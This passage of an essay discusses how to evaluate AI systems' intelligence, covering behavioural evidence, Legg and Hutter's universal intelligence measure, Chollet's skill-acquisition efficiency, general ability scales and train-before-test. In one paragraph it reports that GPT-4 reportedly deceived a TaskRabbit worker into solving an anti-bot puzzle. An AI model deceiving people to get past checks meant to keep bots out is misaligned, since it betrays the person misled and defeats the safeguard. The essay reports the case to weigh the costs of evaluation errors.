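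Someone who follows the rule must therefore treat failure as a sign that a machine has the feature. In Rushing's example, when a rubbish bin fails to answer our questions, we would have to think it more likely that the bin connects words with the world. Rushing proves that this holds for other numbers too, as long as passing and having the feature both count in favour of the ability in the ways the rule assumes.

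A more moderate sceptic could say that behaviour is weak evidence rather than no evidence. Rushing argues that this version either has the same problem or implies that sophisticated behaviour is very common. But sophisticated conversation may now be common among programs trained on huge amounts of human writing, even those that lack the ability in question. The moderate view is therefore more plausible than Rushing allows, at least for conversation. It gives evaluators a reason to design harder tests, but not to ignore the results.

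### The costs of each mistake

According to Rushing, researchers who would discount behaviour worry that testers who credit language models with abilities they lack could hold back useful tools or overlook real harms the models may cause. In 2023, testers reported that GPT-4 had deceived a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a puzzle meant to keep out bots. Mitchell objected that people had guided the model, so the episode was poor evidence that it would deceive anyone on its own initiative. But missing a real ability to deceive could do far more damage than seeing one that isn't there.

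How sure an evaluator needs to be that a model is dangerous depends on the cost of safeguards and the loss they would prevent. Suppose safeguards cost $1 million and would prevent a loss of $100 million if the model turned out to be dangerous. They are worth paying for if the chance of danger is above 1%, so a single suspicious test result might justify them even if the evaluator thought a shortcut was the more likely explanation.

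How a model passes a test matters less for some dangers. A model that breaks into a bank's computers by repeating memorised steps does as much harm as one that worked out the same steps itself. The shortcut does matter if it works only in the test, for instance because the simulated bank had a weakness that no real bank has.

Suppose a diagnostic model would save a hospital $1 million if it worked and cost it $100 million in harm to patients if it didn't. The hospital should use the model only if it is at least about 99% sure that the model works, and a high score on old exam questions wouldn't be enough. It would need to test the model on new patients, including some from another clinic with different scanners, so that the model couldn't pass by relying on accidental features of the original images.

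## Whether a test can be neutral between minds

Someone comparing the intelligence of two minds has no given set of tasks to draw on, whereas a hospital can choose its test cases from the patients it treats. Picking tasks that people care about favours minds like ours, so several researchers have looked for a way to choose tasks that doesn't depend on who is choosing.

A test that counts every possible task equally gives every candidate the same score. Suppose the task is to predict the next digit in a series of 0s and 1s. After 0, 0, 0, half of the possible series continue with 0 and half with 1, so any method of predicting is right half the time across all of them. François Chollet discusses the general result, called the No Free Lunch theorem, in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), the paper that introduced the ARC puzzles. A test can distinguish good predictors from bad ones only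 if someone gives some series more weight than others.

### Simple environments count for more

Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter tried to take the weights from mathematics. Their measure, which Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, set out in full, formalises the idea that intelligence is the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An environment might be a maze or a game of chess. At each step the agent acts, and the environment returns an observation and a numerical reward. The total reward can't exceed 1. The agent's score is

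Υ(π) = Σ 2<sup>−K(μ)</sup> × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect there. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that produces the environment. Σ adds up the results for every environment that a computer could simulate and that stays within the limit on rewards.

Each extra bit of program length halves an environment's weight, so one that needs a 10-bit program counts 1,024 times as much as one that needs 20 bits. Legg and Hutter chose these weights to reward Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Most people asked to continue 2, 4, 6, 8 say 10. Another formula gives those four numbers and then 58, but an intelligence test would mark 58 wrong because 10 follows from a simpler pattern.

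Under this measure, the chess computer Deep Blue gets a very low score because it can only play chess, which is a single, fairly complex environment. A program that only records which actions have earned rewards would score higher, since it makes some progress in almost every environment. Legg and Hutter don't know how people would do. They suggest that our brains may be so specialised for our own senses that we wouldn't score much higher than some learning programs.

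The preference for simplicity can be disputed. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the focus on decisions in many environments but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. An agent that expects simple patterns will do well if the world is simple, and the measure assumes that simple worlds matter most.

Nobody can calculate the score exactly, partly because there are infinitely many environments and partly because a tester would need to know the shortest program that produces each one. To prove that a 50-bit program is the shortest, she would have to rule out every shorter program. Some of those may still be running when she checks, and Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can tell whether a program will ever finish. Legg and Hutter present their formula as a definition and suggest that a practical test could use a sample of environments.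 Legg and Veness worked on such a test in *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) and warned that building one "is not straightforward."

### Changing the language changes the winner

The length of a program depends on the programming language. A language with a built-in command for mazes can describe a maze very briefly, while one designed for text might need a long program for the maze and a short one for a word game.

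Suppose agent A scores 0.9 in a maze and 0.2 in a word game, while agent B scores 0.3 and 0.8. In the first language, the maze takes 1 bit and the word game takes 3, which gives them weights of 0.5 and 0.125. In the second language, the lengths, and so the weights, are swapped.

| Agent | Maze | Word game | Score in the first language | Score in the second language |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.475 | 0.2125 |
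| B | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.25 | 0.4375 |

A scores higher in the first language and B in the second, although neither has changed. Real programs would be much longer, but adding 100 bits to each would shrink all the scores by the same factor and leave the order unchanged.

K depends on a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that runs the programs. Switching to another machine changes K by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a program that translates between the two. That change is small relative to programs millions of bits long, but even a 10-bit translator can change an environment's weight by a factor of 1,024. Legg and Hutter accept that the relative scores of agents can change, though they expect the effect to be minor for very capable agents if the reference machines are simple.

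Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*. They imagine an environment in which one first move earns the full reward forever and another earns nothing forever, and they give this environment 99.9% of the total weight. An agent that happens to make the right first move scores above 0.999, while one that makes the wrong move scores below 0.001, however well it does in the other environments.

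This method can bring AIXI's score close to zero. AIXI is a theoretical agent, impossible to build, that gets the highest possible score on the reference machine it was designed for. Leike and Hutter can also bring any computable agent close to the top score, including one that does nothing. They do this by giving most of the weight to an environment that stops all reward once an agent does anything the favoured agent would not.

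Leike and Hutter's result proves that the measure isn't objective until somebody justifies the choice of reference machine, but not that a measure based on an ordinary programming language would rank an agent that does nothing above a capable learner. They constructed their reference machines to get these results, and they call the machines unnatural. But nobody has found a satisfactory definition of a natural machine. Markus Müller tried in 2010 to define naturalness by how easily machines can simulate one another, and found that the calculation has no stable solution. A tester could require the reference machine to have short translators to and from some standard machine, but she would then have to choose the standard.

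In any ordinary language, a good learner would probably rank above an agent that does nothing. The choice of language is more likely to change the ranking of agents that are good at different things, such as A and B, or a person and a language model.

### Twenty people and a simple learning program

Insa-Cabrera, Dowe and colleagues (2011), in *Comparing humans and AI agents*, turned a simplified version of the theory into a test that people could take in about 20 minutes. A player moves around a set of three to nine cells. Two characters called Good and Evil repeat the same fixed pattern of moves and leave positive and negative rewards, respectively, in the cells they visit. The player has to work out which is which and where they will go next. Average rewards can range from −1 to 1, and a player who moves at random can expect 0.

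The researchers gave tests to 20 people from a university department and to Q-learning, a standard program that learns from experience how much reward to expect from each action in each situation. Each test had seven games and 350 moves. The program received a description of the cells' contents. People saw coloured squares and neutral symbols, because a skull and crossbones for Evil would have given them a hint that the program couldn't use.

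Even a test based on a general theory of computation needs a different interface for each kind of candidate, and a person has to judge whether the interfaces are equally good. Dowe and Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *On the universality of cognitive tests*, give the example of Stephen Hawking, whose limited means of answering would have severely disadvantaged him on a conventional intelligence test.

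People averaged 0.237 and Q-learning 0.259, a difference that was not statistically significant. The published statistics imply a 95% confidence interval of about −0.05 to 0.09 for Q-learning's lead, so either could have the higher true average. Both tended to do worse as the patterns became more complex.

Insa-Cabrera and colleagues concluded that the test wasn't general enough and that its results didn't reflect the real difference in intelligence between Q-learning and a person. Some conditions had favoured the program. The researchers had tried 400 combinations of settings for it on games of this kind, and they could erase its memory between games but not a person's.

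They thought the test's main fault was how it weighted environments. Because it favoured short programs, it was full of simple, repetitive patterns and did little to test social skills or the ability to build on earlier knowledge. They recommended giving more weight to environments that require these abilities.

That is a sensible recommendation, but it brings back the human judgment that the theory was supposed to remove. The researchers rejected the tie because they already believed that people are much more intelligent than Q-learning. They had good reason to, since people can learn many things that Q-learning can't. But if people had tied with an unfamiliar machine instead, the researchers couldn't have told whether the test was faulty or the machine really was as intelligent as people.

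### Skill relative to knowledge and practice

In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet keeps the human standpoint. He complains that developers can get a high score on almost any task by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited practice. OpenAI Five, a program that played the video game Dota 2, trained for the equivalent of 45,000 years and beat top players. But within days of its public release, players who weren't champions had found reliable ways to beat it.

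He therefore defines intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. In outline, each task contributes

skill × generalisation difficulty / (prior knowledge + experience)

The measure averages this over a chosen range of tasks, giving more weight to the tasks the tester values more. *Skill* is the level the system reaches after training. *Prior knowledge* is the share of a good solution that the system contains at the start. *Experience* is the relevant new information the system receives while learning, so information it has already learned doesn't count.

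*Generalisation difficulty* is the share of a good solution that is still missing when you have both the untrained system and the simplest program that fits the practice examples. Chollet illustrates it with two practice examples on a line, −0.75, labelled "false", and 0.15, labelled "true". The simplest program labels only points above zero "true", so it mislabels the next point, −0.1, which should also be "true". A longer program that stores the examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. A learner that keeps only the simplest explanation of past cases may be badly prepared for new ones.

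Suppose two systems both reach a skill of 0.8 on a task with a generalisation difficulty of 0.5. The first starts with prior knowledge of 0.1 and needs experience of 0.3, so its score on Chollet's measure is 0.8 × 0.5 / (0.1 + 0.3), or 1. The second starts with 0.3 and needs 0.5, so it scores 0.5. They would score the same on a test of skill, but by Chollet's measure the second system is half as intelligent on this task. Fast learners also score higher on Legg and Hutter's measure, because they collect more reward, but that measure makes no deduction for prior knowledge.

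Chollet's formula has some of the same problems as theirs. It measures knowledge and experience by the lengths of shortest programs, so nobody can calculate it exactly, and the results depend on the reference machine. He offers it as a guide to designing tests. The tasks should be new to both the system and its developers, and the designer should list all the knowledge the test assumes.

His own list comes from Core Knowledge, a theory in developmental psychology about what people are born with. According to the theory, infants expect objects to hold together and persist, and expect some things to pursue goals. They also have a basic sense of small numbers, distance, direction and whether one thing is inside another. A test built on this list can't use words, arrows or the concept of a cat, a restriction much like the one in ARC-AGI-3.

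Language models fit this scheme badly. Chollet writes that testers shouldn't use such a test on AI systems with more built-in knowledge than it assumes, and a language model has already learned from trillions of words. The formula counts only knowledge that is relevant to the task, so knowing French history would hardly affect a model's rating, while familiarity with grid puzzles would affect it a great deal. But nobody can measure how much of that familiarity a model has, and an ARC score isn't reduced to account for it.

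*The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) reports that ARC systems with similar accuracy differ more than a thousandfold in efficiency, and treats this as support for Chollet's approach. But the figure comes from an analysis of cost and performance. A system can be cheap to run because its developers gave it a lot of relevant knowledge, which would lower its score under Chollet's formula. Chollet discusses efficiency in computing power and energy separately, as possible additions to his definition.

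### A human frame of reference

A test based on human innate knowledge and human tasks seems to measure only human-like intelligence. Chollet agrees, and argues that this is what tests should measure. He compares intelligence to physical fitness. A fit person can run, swim and climb, but would die at once on the surface of Venus. Similarly, people are good at finding the shortest route through a few points on a map, but when researchers asked them for the longest route, they did worse than a simple rule of always going to the farthest remaining point.

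Chollet concludes that human intelligence is specialised and that any measure of intelligence needs a stated range of tasks. He calls a human frame of reference "not only legitimate" but necessary, because tasks that matter to people are the only range we can currently assess meaningfully. He doesn't deny that very different kinds of intelligence could exist or have value.

The No Free Lunch theorem and Leike and Hutter's result support Chollet's claim that a measure of intelligence needs some frame of reference, but they don't show that the frame has to be human. A biologist could weight tasks by how much they matter to crows, and a person might do poorly on that test. Chollet chose human tasks for a practical reason, which is a good one if the question is whether a machine can learn what people learn. A low score then shows that the machine is bad at learning those things, not that it is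 unintelligent in every sense.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) also objects that a benchmark built around one class of abstract puzzle may measure aptitude for those puzzles rather than general intelligence. Researchers can check this by seeing whether systems that do well on ARC also learn other skills quickly. Chollet himself says that a good benchmark should come with statistical evidence of how well it predicts success on real tasks.

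*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, questions the definition itself. It accepts that learning skills efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that this is all we mean by the word.

### Rating what each question demands

José Hernández-Orallo, who helped run the 2011 experiment, has since worked on a more practical approach with Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues. Their 2025 paper, *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, rates both questions and AI systems on the same 18 scales. Eleven scales cover cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover other things that make a question hard.

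Each scale runs from 0 to "5 or above", with a written description and three examples for each level. In a well-known puzzle, for example, Sally puts a marble in a basket and Anne moves it to a box while Sally is away. Working out where Sally will look might require level 4 in understanding other minds but level 0 in quantitative reasoning. A language model used the descriptions to rate 16,108 questions, and the researchers compared some of its ratings with people's.

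The two remaining scales are meant to separate ability from the effects of test design. One rates how unusual a question is, because a model may have memorised a common one. The other rates its volume, because ten easy additions marked as a single question are harder to get entirely right than one addition but require no more mathematical ability. The researchers also rate how hard it is to guess the answer, separately from these scales.

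A system's results on these questions determine its ability level on each scale. If a system is at level 2 in logical reasoning, it will probably fail a question that demands level 4, however much it knows. An average score, such as DeepSeek-R1's 79.8% on a mathematics contest, can't be used to predict which problems a system will solve.

Zhou and colleagues tested 15 language models this way and found that many benchmarks make demands their designers didn't intend, or lack questions at some levels of the ability they are meant to measure. A model's size largely determined its level on the knowledge scales. Models that write out long reasoning did better at quantitative and logical reasoning and, to the researchers' surprise, at understanding other minds. The ratings predicted success on individual questions better than the methods the team compared them with, especially on new tasks and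 benchmarks. *Nature* published the work in 2026, as Microsoft's *ADeLe* notes.

The scales are less tied to people than an IQ test is. The team drew on animal research and AI as well as human psychology, and thinks some standard human categories, such as working memory and processing speed, reveal little about AI systems. But people still chose the abilities and wrote the levels, and they wanted the scales to be understandable to humans. A machine might have trouble with something that no scale describes, as models did with letters hidden inside tokens.

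If some questions depend on an ability that the scales leave out, the predictions should go wrong on those questions, which would give the researchers a reason to add a scale. Accurate predictions show that the scales are useful, but not that they are neutral. All 15 systems were language models, so the results can't show that level 4 means the same for a machine as for a person, which would require measurement invariance between the two.

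### The same practice for every model

Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026) reports that the computer scientist Moritz Hardt, who has written a new book on benchmarks, calls them "the mistake that made machine learning." He and his colleagues Ricardo Dominguez-Olmedo and Florian Dorner pointed out a narrower kind of unfairness, in which some developers train their models on material that resembles popular benchmarks. This makes models hard to compare, though it needn't be cheating, since a school may also give its pupils practice papers.

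Suppose model C beats model D by 70% to 60% on one mathematics benchmark, while D beats C by 65% to 55% on another. C may be better at the kind of mathematics in the first benchmark, or its developer may have trained it on many questions in that format. To find out which, Hardt's group gives both models the same extra training for each benchmark before testing them, a method called *train-before-test*. If D then wins on both benchmarks, C's original lead probably came from training on similar questions.

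*Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that equal preparation made models' rankings more consistent across related benchmarks. It introduces a form of preparation that needs no separate training set. A model trains on one example from the benchmark, practises on the remaining questions without the answers, and is then tested on those questions. After this preparation, the models' rankings on GSM8K and a similar benchmark, MathQA, agreed much more closely than before.

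We would expect more agreement if unequal practice had been distorting the rankings. But this agreement doesn't show that the benchmarks measure mathematical reasoning, since larger models can score higher on all of them. The same practice material may also suit one model better than another. And outside testers can't retrain a model unless its developer gives them the means.

A customer who uses the model as sold also learns little from a score measured after extra training. The method doesn't give people and machines equal preparation either. A tester can give both the same 50 practice questions, but that doesn't remove the difference between a person's lifetime of seeing and moving and a model's training on trillions of words.

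### Testing for a stated purpose

A tester with a definite purpose doesn't need to be neutral, because the purpose determines how much each ability should count. Chollet accepts that measuring skill alone is valid when the measure captures exactly what someone wants, such as a machine that only plays chess.

Suppose a delivery company is choosing between agents A and B, and 80% of its work resembles the maze and 20% the word game. Weighted by that mix, A scores 0.76 and B 0.40, so the company should choose A. For a publisher with the opposite mix, A scores 0.34 and B 0.70, so the publisher should choose B. Each company sets the weights by counting the work it needs done, so the two can choose differently without disagreeing about anything.

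How much to adapt a test to its candidates also depends on the test's purpose. A publisher that will use B as sold should test it that way, while one that plans to train it on its own books should compare the models after preparing them equally. An awkward answer format should count against A only if the publisher can't change the format in its own software.

A test designed for a specific purpose can still suffer from contamination or use cases that don't resemble the real work, and its results are little help in predicting performance on other work. If the delivery company starts answering customers' letters, it can't predict from A's good result in the maze how well A will do. Ratings on common scales are more useful here, because the company can rate the new task's demands, compare them with A's abilities, and predict A's performance before it has any results. It should then check the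 prediction on a sample of real letters.
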